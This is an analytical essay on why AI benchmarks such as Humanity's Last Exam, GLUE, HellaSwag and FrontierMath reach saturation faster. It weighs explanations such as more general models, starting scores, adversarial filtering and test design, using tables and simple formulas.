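Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen very fast, but the test is not close to saturation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 13.4% as the best score when the test was released in early 2025. Stanford HAI's series starts lower, at under 10%, and reaches 38.3% by the end of that year, a gain of about 30 percentage points. The record was 44.7% in April 2026, and Fable 5 raised it to 53% in June despite refusing 9% of the questions. If those refusals counted as wrong answers, it got about 58% of the questions it attempted right.

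The 30-point gain that Stanford HAI reports is real, but it doesn't support the adjacent claim that tests are being "saturated in months". A top score of 38% is far from saturation, and more than a year after the test's release, the best model still missed nearly half of the questions.

The same chapter reports that accuracy on MathArena, which uses problems from new mathematics contests, rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December. But MathArena's contents change with each contest, so it has no single release date from which to measure time to saturation.

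On TaxEval, a set of more than 1,500 tax questions, the top 15 models all score between 74% and 77%, a gap that could be due to chance. The test would count as saturated under the statistical rule, but the best models still get almost a quarter of the answers wrong. Unless many of the reference answers are faulty, this looks more like the stagnation that Akhtar and colleagues describe.

OSWorld is a stronger example of models quickly catching up with people. Stanford HAI reports that model scores rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. Computer science students scored about 72%, typically taking two minutes per task. The remaining gap is about 21 of the 369 tasks. The report presents the rise as progress during 2025, but it also gives 12% as the top of the range that the strongest models had "historically" reached, so the full rise may have taken longer than a year.

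By February 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had already reached 84.6%, while the fifth-best was 68.8%. With a gap of about 16 points among the top five entries, the test is still useful for comparing them, though it may not be for long.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that the best AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own, matched the professional standard on 2.5% of the benchmark's projects, or six out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the record then rose to 4.2% and, with Fable 5, to 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

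Better models only partly explain this rise. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the work and send it back for revision, which improved the results. Nobody has separated the effect of these changes from that of newer models.

Scores also depend on how people judge the projects. An automated judge that the Center tried accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. Replacing the human judges would have made the test appear to saturate much faster. Comparing the 41.3% with the earlier scores assumes that judging standards stayed the same.

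The test is still very useful for comparing models. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%, some 20 points behind Fable 5.2, and chance could explain a gap of only about eight points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, points out that Fable 5.2 barely improved on Opus 5.5 on some other benchmarks, but highlights its gain on the Remote Labor Index as large and important.

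### MirrorCode and tasks solved before release

The time from a test's release to its saturation doesn't include progress made while the test is being built. MirrorCode, a programming benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, is an example. A model receives the documentation for an existing program and can run the program, but can't see its source code. It must write a new program that behaves identically.

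Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who did most of the technical work on MirrorCode, originally expected the benchmark to be very hard for AI systems. In Epoch's May 2026 podcast, he said that models had since solved many of the tasks from the project's early phase. METR had already published preliminary results in April in *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), with a title saying that AI could do some coding tasks lasting weeks. Adamczewski estimated that one of the hardest solved tasks, whose original program has about 16,000 lines of code, would take an engineer multiple weeks without AI. He called this guess "extremely speculative", and nobody had timed people on the tasks.

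Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full benchmark in June. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that by then every tested model could reliably recreate the small programs, but none could recreate the largest. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44%. Epoch AI's regular leaderboard uses 15 of the 25 programs and leaves out the small ones.

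MirrorCode would have been saturated at release if it had contained only small programs. It is still useful because its makers could include much larger ones. Most tests probably lose some of their useful life before publication, since their makers choose the difficulty months earlier. The time from release to saturation doesn't include this loss, which grows as models improve faster.

### Comparison with tests from 2018–2021

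Of the seven tests, GPQA Diamond saturated after about 24 months and SWE-bench Verified after about 18. FrontierMath is borderline at 19 months. The other four had not saturated when last measured, though OSWorld and ARC-AGI-2 were last measured in early 2026 and their status may well have changed since.

These intervals are shorter than was typical a few years earlier. The 13 tests from 2018 to 2021 on R0bk's list took a median of 30 months to saturate. But five of those 13 saturated within 13 months, faster than any of the three recent tests. GPQA would match the slowest of those five only if surpassing the experts' score counted as saturation.

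The comparison also favours short intervals among the newer tests, because none of them is old enough to have taken four or five years to saturate. A fairer comparison is how many tests had saturated within two years of release. Four of the seven recent tests are at least two years old, and two of those had saturated by that age (GPQA only just), or three if FrontierMath counts as saturated. Five of the 13 older tests had saturated by the same age.

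That is a share of 50% or 75%, up from 38%. The older share is probably too high because R0bk's list includes only tests that models eventually beat, so the real increase could be larger. But there are only four recent tests, so reclassifying one changes the recent share by 25 points. Time to saturation seems to have shortened moderately since 2018–2021, to around a year and a half to two years for major tests rather than a few months.

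## The view that general-purpose models improve faster

The most direct explanation for shorter benchmark lifespans is that AI systems improve faster than they used to. A related claim is that a single model now improves on many benchmarks at once, whereas researchers once had to build a separate system for each. The two claims often appear together, but the second could shorten lifespans even if the first were false.

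A simple formula keeps them apart. Suppose that progress on a test starts only when a team begins serious work on it. Then

$$L = w + \frac{h}{g}$$

where $L$ is the release-to-saturation interval, $w$ is the wait before that work begins, $h$ is the gain in ability that systems then need, and $g$ is the gain they make each month. If a test waits a year for attention and then needs 24 units of ability at one unit a month, it lasts 36 months. Doubling the rate of progress would cut this to 24 months. Removing the wait would also cut it to 24 months, with no change in the rate.

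A benchmark could go a long time without new results, and many got barely any attention. Almost half of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected had results from fewer than three dates.

### From one system per test to one model for many

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) traces how language research moved away from single-purpose systems. Researchers first trained word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, and fed them into a network designed for one task. Later they used networks that took a word's context into account, but they still designed the rest of the system for the task. To score well on a new benchmark, a team had to choose a design, train it on that benchmark's examples and tune it.

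In 2018 this became much quicker. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a single network on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, mainly by having it fill in missing words from the text on both sides. For each test, they then added a small output layer and fine-tuned the network, which means they continued training it on the test's own examples. Anyone starting from the pretrained network could reproduce each result in an hour or less on one Cloud TPU, a Google machine for AI computing.

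BERT set records on eleven language tasks. It scored 80.5 on the GLUE leaderboard, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model, which also combined pretraining with fine-tuning. Pretraining helped most on tasks with little training data. On RTE, a GLUE task with 2,500 training examples, BERT scored 70.1, compared with a best score of 61.7 before GPT. On a sentiment task with 67,000 examples, BERT gained less than two points, though scores were already above 93.

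Specialised systems could still do very well when enough people worked on a test. Before BERT scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, the record was already 91.7, well above the original human score of 86.8. BERT's advantage was that a team could move to the next test without designing a new system, though the team still needed training examples for that test and a separate fine-tuned copy of the model.

GPT-3 removed those two requirements in 2020. Brown and colleagues put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples in its input, without changing the model itself. They trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and found that scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, even though nobody had trained the models for those tasks.

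At first, this convenience came with much lower accuracy. The table compares GPT-3, given worked examples in its input, with the best fine-tuned models of the time.

| Test | GPT-3 | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| AI2 ARC, harder questions | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| WinoGrande | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| SuperGLUE | 71.8 | 89.0 |

GPT-3's scores also varied widely by task. Within SuperGLUE, it scored 92.0 on a task about causes and effects but did no better than guessing on one about word meanings. So in 2020, this general-purpose model struggled on tests that fine-tuned models had already mastered. Its main advantage was that it could attempt almost any text-based test on the day the test came out.

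GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and reasoning models in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, taught o1 to work through problems in steps. Scores could then rise without a new model, because users could let the same one work for longer. On AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. OpenAI raised this to 83% by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000.

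For ordinary question-and-answer tests, the wait before models can be tested on a new benchmark has almost disappeared. The wait is somewhat longer for agents, the latest development, because testers have to build a working environment for them.

### Four tests that ended in the same month

R0bk's list counts the ages of AI2 ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU up to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The last column shows how long each test would have lasted if GPT-4 had come out a year later and nothing else had ended the test first.

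| Benchmark | Released | Age in March 2023 (months) | Age in March 2024 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 ARC | March 2018 | 60 | 72 |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 46 | 58 |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | 44 | 56 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 30 | 42 |

The same event ended the recorded lifespans of all four tests, so each month's delay in a test's release shortened its lifespan by a month. If the event had come a year later, every lifespan would have been a year longer, but the downward slope would have been the same. The fall from 60 months for the 2018 test to 30 for the 2020 test therefore can't show whether progress sped up.

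Something similar seems to have happened in 2019, soon after BERT. SQuAD, TriviaQA, GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE came out between 2016 and 2019, and all five lasted until 2019, judging by their release dates and their ages on R0bk's list. SuperGLUE came out almost three years after SQuAD and lasted 29 months less. These are some of the best-known examples of shrinking lifespans, and much of the shrinkage comes from all five ending in the same year.

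The two clusters also help explain why some tests from 2018 and 2019 saturated quickly and others slowly. Fine-tuned models saturated the quick ones by the end of 2019. Three of the four slow ones stayed on the list until GPT-4.

This effect doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. If ability rises at a constant rate, models will saturate tests of equal difficulty at the same time, and the newest test will have lasted the shortest time. The time from release to saturation stays constant only if each new test is harder than the last by as much as models improved between the two releases.

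The shared date in March 2023 partly reflects what R0bk chose to count, since fine-tuned systems had already passed the human score on two of the four tests. *ST-MoE* (2022) reported 96.1% on WinoGrande's development set in February, compared with 94.0% for people. That October, *Task Compass* (2022) reported 95.94% on HellaSwag using three models together, just above the human 95.60%. If fine-tuned systems count, WinoGrande took 31 months to reach the human baseline instead of 44, and HellaSwag took 41 instead of 46.

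That weakens the claim that general models made these tests saturate sooner. Fine-tuned models saturated them first, though as *ST-MoE* notes, fine-tuning takes extra training and a different model for each task. March 2023 was the first time a single model did well enough on all four tests for R0bk to count them as finished.

### Three waves of saturation

On Epoch AI's podcast in May 2026, Greg Burnham described three times when a new kind of ability made many tests too easy. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to do the simpler question-answering and language tasks. Reasoning models then saturated some of the mathematics tests. Most recently, coding agents started to "just work" and could do tasks that benchmark makers had expected to be hard.

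The second wave is the easiest to check because there are scores from just before and after o1. The table compares the o1 models with models that answer without extended reasoning. The first three rows compare o1 with GPT-4o. The AIME figures are OpenAI's own, and *openai GPT o1* (2024), a summary of the company's results, gives those for MATH. A commenter in *OpenAI o1*, a forum thread about the release, posted the scores for NYT Connections, a newspaper word puzzle. The last five rows use data from Epoch AI and compare the o1 models with the best model without extended reasoning released by the end of 2024.

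| Test | What it tests | Without extended reasoning | o1 models | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 12% | 74% | +62 |
| NYT Connections | Grouping related words | 26.5 | 87.1 | +61 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 60.3% | 94.8% | +35 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 57% | 77% | +20 |
| Aider Polyglot | Programming | 51.6% | 61.7% | +10 |
| FrontierMath | Research-level maths | 2% | 9% | +7 |
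| SimpleBench | Common-sense problems | 41% | 42% | +1 |
| VPCT | Physics in simple pictures | 40% | 37% | −3 |

The gains from reasoning models were much larger on some tests than on others, and were largest on problems that a model can solve by working through text step by step. On SimpleBench, o1-preview set a record in September 2024, but a Claude model without extended reasoning almost matched it the next month. The VPCT record had risen only to 45% by February 2025, with GPT-4.5, before OpenAI's o4-mini reached 58% in April. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes o1's scores on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles as "only modest", despite the model's impressive results elsewhere.

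The size of o1's gain on MATH also depends on the comparison model. The gain is about 35 points over GPT-4o but about 12 points over Qwen-2.5-72B, which came out a week after o1-preview. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 83.1% without extended reasoning in its developer's own tests.

MATH does seem to have reached saturation with this wave. It came out in March 2021, so the 42 months on R0bk's list end in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI said then that MATH was no longer good at telling frontier models apart, which is hard to reconcile with a 35-point gap between two of its own models. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* explains that Epoch used only the 1,324 hardest test problems because models had not yet saturated them. Soon afterwards, models clearly had little room left to improve on the benchmark. The top 13 models on Vals AI's *MATH 500 leaderboard*, now archived, all score between 94.2%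 and 96.4%, and with 500 questions, chance alone could produce a gap that large.

GPQA's date is less certain. According to *openai GPT o1*, o1-preview scored 73.3%, but it scored only 50% when Epoch AI ran the test. In Epoch's figures, the big jump came with the full o1 model in December 2024, and there was still room for higher scores after that.

### Jumps and plateaus

Progress that comes in jumps may be no faster on average, because scores can rise sharply with a new kind of model and then barely change for two years. In 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus made a similar argument using MMLU in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. Scores had jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but they hardly changed with GPT-4 Turbo about a year later.

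Marcus himself acknowledged a weakness in this evidence: a model that scores about 85% can't gain another 30 points on a test that stops at 100%. R0bk counts MMLU as one of four tests finished in March 2023, so saturation would flatten the curve after that date whether or not models kept improving.

Some scientists had a similar impression from using the models. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* quotes Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit FutureHouse. He said that observers had been surprised and disappointed that chatbots hadn't become better at supporting scientific tasks in the year and a half after GPT-4, and that o1 changed this.

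GPQA scores had far more room to rise than MMLU scores, and they don't show much of a plateau. In Epoch AI's data, the best score by a model without extended reasoning rose from 31% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 57% in September 2024, or about 1.7 points a month. That same September, o1-mini set the overall record at 62%. The full o1 raised it to 77% in December, and later models added another 10 points over the next seven months. So o1 was a jump on top of fairly steady progress. Whether there was a plateau depends on the difficulty of the test. On FrontierMath, no model from before December 2024 scored above 2%, so the same period looks completely flat.

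The other reply to the objection is that the jumps have come closer together. About four years passed between the cluster of tests that ended in 2019 and the release of GPT-4, and the first o1 model followed 18 months later. The third wave is hard to date, because Stanford HAI describes 2025 as the year when agents moved from answering questions to completing tasks, while Burnham spoke in May 2026 of a spike that had just happened. The last gap could therefore be anywhere from under a year to about 20 months.

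This gives the reply some support, but nearly all of it comes from one long gap before GPT-4. The two later gaps may well be equal. The third wave also may not have been a jump. In the developers' results that Stanford HAI lists for SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 64% in March 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 77% in September, which looks more like a climb over several months.

Even a clear trend towards more frequent jumps wouldn't prove that general-purpose models are improving faster, because the jumps might also be getting smaller. Comparing the size of a jump on MMLU with one on SWE-bench Verified requires a common scale of difficulty.

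### Unrelated and little-used tests

If general ability drives saturation, seemingly unrelated tests should saturate at about the same time. This should include tests that hardly anyone uses, since a model that is better at everything will improve on them even if its developer ignores them. If developers' attention were the main cause, famous tests would saturate before obscure ones.

Correlations between benchmarks seem to be strong evidence for general ability, but they probably overstate it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different tests rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation is 0.79 for two tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Epoch AI warns that the spread of release dates inflates these numbers, because almost any test will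 rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, even if the two tests measure unrelated abilities.

Burnham looked for the shared factor more directly in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. One combination, with positive weights on the various tests, accounted for about half of the variation. Many models were missing some scores, so Burnham estimated them from the scores of similar models. These estimates may have made the common pattern look stronger.

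The second combination was weaker and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers were all versions of Claude. Burnham takes this as slight evidence that a developer's priorities matter, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

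Other researchers disagree about whether there is one general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found a single factor and one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling).

Scores on different benchmarks can rise together for two reasons. In what Burnham calls the "deep" case, a single underlying ability improves and raises performance on everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. His example of the contingent case is AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models looked more like the deep case, since training on ordinary web text helped them beat specialised systems on many tasks. Famous benchmarks would saturate together in both cases, so little-used benchmarks are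 a better test of which case holds.

NYT Connections is the best example among the o1 results. It was a hobbyist's test with 436 puzzles, and o1-preview scored more than three times as high as GPT-4o. OpenAI seems unlikely to have targeted it. Published solutions may have been in o1-preview's training data, but many of them were probably in GPT-4o's too, and it still scored poorly. But o1 brought no improvement on VPCT, another little-used test. These results suggest a broad ability to reason in text that does not automatically extend to pictures.

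A better experiment would use tests that developers have never seen. Burnham suggested on Epoch AI's podcast that researchers could keep two unrelated benchmarks hidden, such as one of routine office work and one of video games, and see whether scores on both rise at the same time. Even then, he said, a developer might have happened to buy training tasks that closely resemble one of the hidden tests.

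## The view that starting scores and test design explain it

A benchmark can saturate quickly even if AI improves at a constant rate. If the best system already scores 70% at release and people score 87%, one good new method may be enough to saturate it. On this view, how long a benchmark lasts depends mostly on what kind of task its makers chose and how much room they left above existing systems' scores.

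GLUE fits this description well. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled the benchmark from existing datasets, and their best system scored 70.0. A system that averaged word vectors, and so ignored word order, scored 58.9. They had no human score for the nine tasks, so they couldn't have known how much headroom the benchmark had. A year later, in *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired non-experts, gave them brief instructions and 20 examples per task, and got an average score of 87.1. The headroom at release had been only about 17 points, and BERT closed more than half of it within the year. By early July 2019 another model had reached 88.4, according to Wang and colleagues. Models therefore passed the human baseline in just under fifteen months, slightly sooner than the press coverage from August suggests.

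### Starting gaps and lifespans

The table lists nine tests in order of their starting gap. The lifespans of the five tests from 2016 to 2019 come from R0bk's list. "Guessing" means answering at random or, for SuperGLUE, always giving the most common answer.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Starting score | Human score or ceiling | Gap (points) | Lifespan (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (2018) | – | 70.0 | 87.1 | 17 | 13 |
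| SuperGLUE (2019) | 47.1 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 18 | 5 |
| SWAG (2018) | 25 | 59.2 | 88 | 29 | 5 |
| SQuAD (2016) | 4.3 | 51.0 | 86.8 | 36 | 34 |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | – | 42 | 81 | 39 | 24 |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 25 | 47.3 | 95.6 | 48 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | – | 33 | 84 (estimated ceiling) | 51 | 18 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | – | 13 | 100 (maximum) | 87 | Not saturated by June 2026 |
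| FrontierMath (2024) | – | Under 2 | 100 (maximum) | 98 | 19 (borderline) |

A dash marks a figure not cited here. The gaps for the last two tests are overstated because some of their reference answers are probably wrong, which puts the real ceilings below 100%.

Tests with larger gaps tended to last longer. The three with gaps under 30 points lasted 13 months or less, while the next four lasted at least 18. The rank correlation for those seven tests is 0.63, where 1 would mean that a larger gap always went with lasting longer. With only seven tests, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in seven.

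The correlation depends heavily on one disputed date. R0bk gives SuperGLUE five months, but the best fine-tuned model in the 2020 comparison with GPT-3 still scored 89.0, just under the human 89.8. A post by Reshmi Ghosh puts the time to human level at 1.6 years (about 19 months). With that figure, the correlation falls to 0.46.

The gap in points can also mislead, because a test's scale effectively starts at the score for guessing. Measured from there, the best systems at release had already covered 54% of the distance to the human score on SWAG, and 57% on both SQuAD and SuperGLUE. Despite these similar starting positions, SQuAD took 34 months to saturate on R0bk's list, while the other two took five months each. Timing probably explains much of the difference, because the list shows all three saturating within about a year of BERT's release.

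Benchmark makers can't easily create a large gap between human and machine scores by choosing hard tasks. To build SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to suggest tasks and got about 30. They discarded unsuitable ones, tested a BERT-based system and a group of people on the rest, and dropped tasks that were too easy for the machine or too hard for untrained people. SuperGLUE's average gap was still 18 points, only about one more than GLUE's. The gap was 35 points on the pronoun task but only about 10 on four of the other seven.

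Two of the eight tasks came from GLUE because they were the hardest ones left, but systems were already improving on both. On RTE, where a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, scores had risen from about 56% at GLUE's launch to 86.3%. On GLUE's version of the pronoun task, researchers had raised the best score from 65.1% to 90.4% within a few months by generating extra training examples. Wang and colleagues still expected the remaining gaps on both tasks to be hard to close.

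The larger problem for this view is that starting gaps have grown. The table's five tests from 2016 to 2019 have a median gap of 29 points, and all four newer tests have gaps of at least 39. If the starting gap were the main influence on how long a test lasts, the newer tests should have lasted longer than the older ones, but they seem to have lasted about as long or less. Small gaps can help explain why GLUE and SuperGLUE saturated so quickly, but not why tests with much larger gaps are now saturating in about two years. MNIST, which started with a small gap and lasted more than a decade, doesn't fit this view either.

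The other half of this view is that newer tests might be easier to saturate than their starting scores suggest, because of how their makers chose the questions.

### Adversarial filtering

A benchmark's makers can get a low starting score by running a current model on a pool of questions and dropping the ones it answers correctly. This is the simplest form of what researchers call adversarial filtering. In multiple-choice tests, the makers can instead keep the question and replace the wrong answers that are too easy to spot.

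*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the second version. Each question gives the start of a scene from a video caption and four possible endings. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The right endings come from real captions, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

The researchers had the language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and then repeated these steps:

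1. Split the questions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a filter model on the larger part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the smaller part, find wrong endings that the filter model recognises easily, and swap in ones that it finds more convincing.

The researchers stopped filtering when the filter model's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Human workers then removed endings that were nonsense or as good as the real one. The best existing system scored 59.2% on the finished test. A majority vote of five workers scored 88%, and one of the researchers scored 85%.

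BERT soon scored over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated why by giving BERT damaged versions of the questions. With only the four endings and no scene, BERT still scored 74.8%. Scrambling the words of each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. With both changes, it scored 60.4%, more than the previous best system had scored on the intact test. BERT was mostly recognising machine-written text and hardly needed to understand the scene.

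The original filter had looked for this sort of giveaway, but it used weak models that checked features such as length and word choice. Even when the large version of BERT filtered SWAG's machine-written endings, its accuracy never dropped below about 75%, because the old language model that produced them wrote too differently from people. When OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the endings instead, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

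HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a how-to website, and gave them two-sentence endings. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to write something that people would find absurd but BERT would not classify as wrong. People scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, so little of what it had learned carried over to a very similar task.

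HellaSwag took 41 to 46 months to saturate, depending on whether fine-tuned systems count, while SWAG took five. Both tests used adversarial filtering, so the technique alone can't explain the difference. HellaSwag's better-written wrong answers and stronger filter probably helped it last longer. It also came out after BERT, so there was no comparable jump in model ability during its first few months.

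HellaSwag saturated much sooner than its paper projected. The paper extrapolated from the computing power behind existing models and estimated that human-level performance would take a billion hours on a fast graphics processor, or over 100,000 years, unless algorithms improved.

### Why filtered tests can get easier quickly

Removing the questions that a model answers correctly always lowers that model's score, but the remaining questions may not be much harder for other models. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post by shash42, gives an extreme example. A model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, and the benchmark's makers keep only the 30% it got wrong, so its score at launch is 0%. A new model that is no better, but makes its mistakes at random on different questions, will score 70%.

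Suppose that 500 of 1,000 candidate questions are beyond all current models, and that each model independently has a 70% chance of getting each of the other 500 right. Removing the questions that one model answers correctly leaves about 650, including 150 that the model could have answered but happened to get wrong. A second model of equal ability would get about 105 of those 150 right and score 16% on the filtered test. If the makers kept only questions that five such models all got wrong, about one of the 500 answerable questions would remain, and a sixth model of equal ability would score close to zero. Real models share many of their mistakes, as the post acknowledges, so the true effect is smaller.

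Using several models removes most of the luck, but it can't make the remaining questions hard for the next generation of models. Zellers and colleagues tested this for HellaSwag by filtering its WikiHow questions with a smaller version of BERT. The large version, with three times as many parameters, scored 63% on those questions, compared with about 41% on questions filtered with the large version itself. Using a model just one size larger than the filter therefore removed roughly 20 points of the apparent difficulty. They stressed, however, that the larger model was still far from solving the test.

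Humanity's Last Exam applies filtering to whole questions. Experts wrote them, and the organisers rejected those that leading models could already answer. This avoids SWAG's main weakness, since models can't score well just by spotting machine-written text. But the screening models might have answered some of the accepted questions on another try, so part of the early rise in scores may be the kind of rebound shash42 describes. Unless the screening was very poor, that rebound can't explain most of the rise to 53% by June 2026.

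### Tasks that are easy to grade

The format of a test also affects how long it lasts. In May 2026, Epoch AI described the usual recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. It called this recipe obsolete and advised benchmark makers to drop at least one of its elements.

These features became standard because they make a test easy to build and run. SuperGLUE required an automatic score and existing public training data, and it favored simple inputs and outputs so that nobody would have to design a special system for each task. These features also made it easier for a new model to do well. Training data were ready, any model that handled text could enter, and a developer could see almost immediately whether a change had helped. Automatic grading is even more useful to developers who train models by trial and reward,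 because the grader can supply the reward.

Easy formats can also leave shortcuts. According to shash42, a simple classifier can often pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question, because the artificial wrong answers have something in common. At least half of the questions on MMMU Pro, a test that is supposed to require looking at images, can be answered without the image. Such a shortcut may not affect scores at launch, but a later model can find it and score much higher without getting better at the intended task. shash42 recommends training a model on similar questions before release to see which tricks it learns, and praises GPQA's makers for using this method to remove questions.

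Some evidence suggests that models have more room to improve on other formats. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears, top models got about 40% right. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News in April 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was saturated, but that the multilingual and multimodal versions, which use other programming languages and images, were not. These examples don't show that the formats will stay unsaturated for long, because a single model can raise the top score sharply. On GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over very long texts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 80% when no earlier model had reached 40%.

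Care in writing the questions may matter too. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found that those curated by experts tended to resist saturation better. But experts mostly write questions for tests that are meant to be very difficult, so it's hard to tell how much of the resistance comes from their care and how much from the difficulty.

### Low starting scores and the spread of difficulty

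*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) reports Press's advice that benchmark makers should aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, and that a test on which the best model scores 80% at launch is already dead. Press also suggests thinking in terms of a score of "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

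The lower limit is also sensible, because if every model scores zero, the test can't show which one is best, and its makers can't be sure that the questions are solvable. The limit does require a large test, because with 300 questions the lowest possible score above zero is 0.33%.

A benchmark that starts near zero doesn't necessarily last long. FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index both started below 3%. FrontierMath was close to saturation after 19 months, partly because of corrected answers, and the Remote Labor Index passed 40% in about a year. HellaSwag started at 47% and lasted at least twice as long as FrontierMath seems likely to last.

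Defenders of the design view can reply that a starting score counts only the questions a model gets right. It doesn't show whether the others are slightly too hard or far too hard. Suppose that every question has a difficulty, and a model answers all the questions whose difficulty is below its ability. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a model with ability $c$ will score

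$$\text{score} = \Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table shows three invented tests on which ability starts at zero and rises by one unit a month.

| Test | Spread ($\sigma$) | At release | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Months to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hard, narrow spread | 5 | 2% | 20% | 63% | 94% | 17 |
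| B: hard, wide spread | 15 | 2% | 5% | 11% | 20% | 50 |
| C: moderate, very wide spread | 20 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% | 26 |

Tests A and B look equally hard at release, but B takes three times as long to saturate. Test C also takes longer than A, even though half of its questions are already solved at release. Most of A's questions fall in a narrow range of difficulty just above the best model's ability, so a modest improvement is enough to solve nearly all of them at about the same time.

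Real tests are probably less symmetrical. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that difficulty has a long tail, with many questions that models solve early and a few that resist for a long time. They express a question's ability to separate leading models as

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the question's difficulty and $c$ is the ability of the best models. The function $\phi$ is largest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't distinguish between them. The last term, in which $z$ runs from 0 to 1, lowers the value if the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. As models improve, more of a test's usefulness comes from its hardest questions. Scores on a test with a long tail of hard questions can therefore rise quickly to 80%, and the test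 can remain informative for years afterward, provided that the last questions are really hard and don't just have errors in the answer key.

Ghosh makes a similar argument about MMLU. She says models took about four years to reach human level on it because harder and broader tests take longer to master. MMLU's many subjects may well have given it a wide spread of difficulty. But R0bk counts only 30 months for MMLU, less than for HellaSwag, which tests one narrow skill.

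The reply supports the design view only if recent tests have narrow spreads, and some appear to. Epoch AI found that SWE-bench Verified mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a small set of well-known software projects. On FrontierMath, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems by October 2025, more than twice the best single score from that August. More than half of the problems were therefore within reach of some model on some attempt well before any single score was that high.

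A benchmark's questions may span a narrow range of difficulty through no fault of its makers, because questions that differ greatly in difficulty for people may differ little for a model. Claude Fable 5, for example, did about as well on FrontierMath's Tier 4 as on the supposedly easier tiers.

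## The view that more effort is aimed at each test

Developers may also be ending benchmarks sooner by working on the benchmarks themselves. The formula $L = w + h/g$ assumes that a score rises only as fast as models' ability does. Suppose instead that a developer prepares a model for one test, and that the preparation is worth $b$ units of ability there and nothing elsewhere. Then

$$L = w + \frac{h-b}{g}$$

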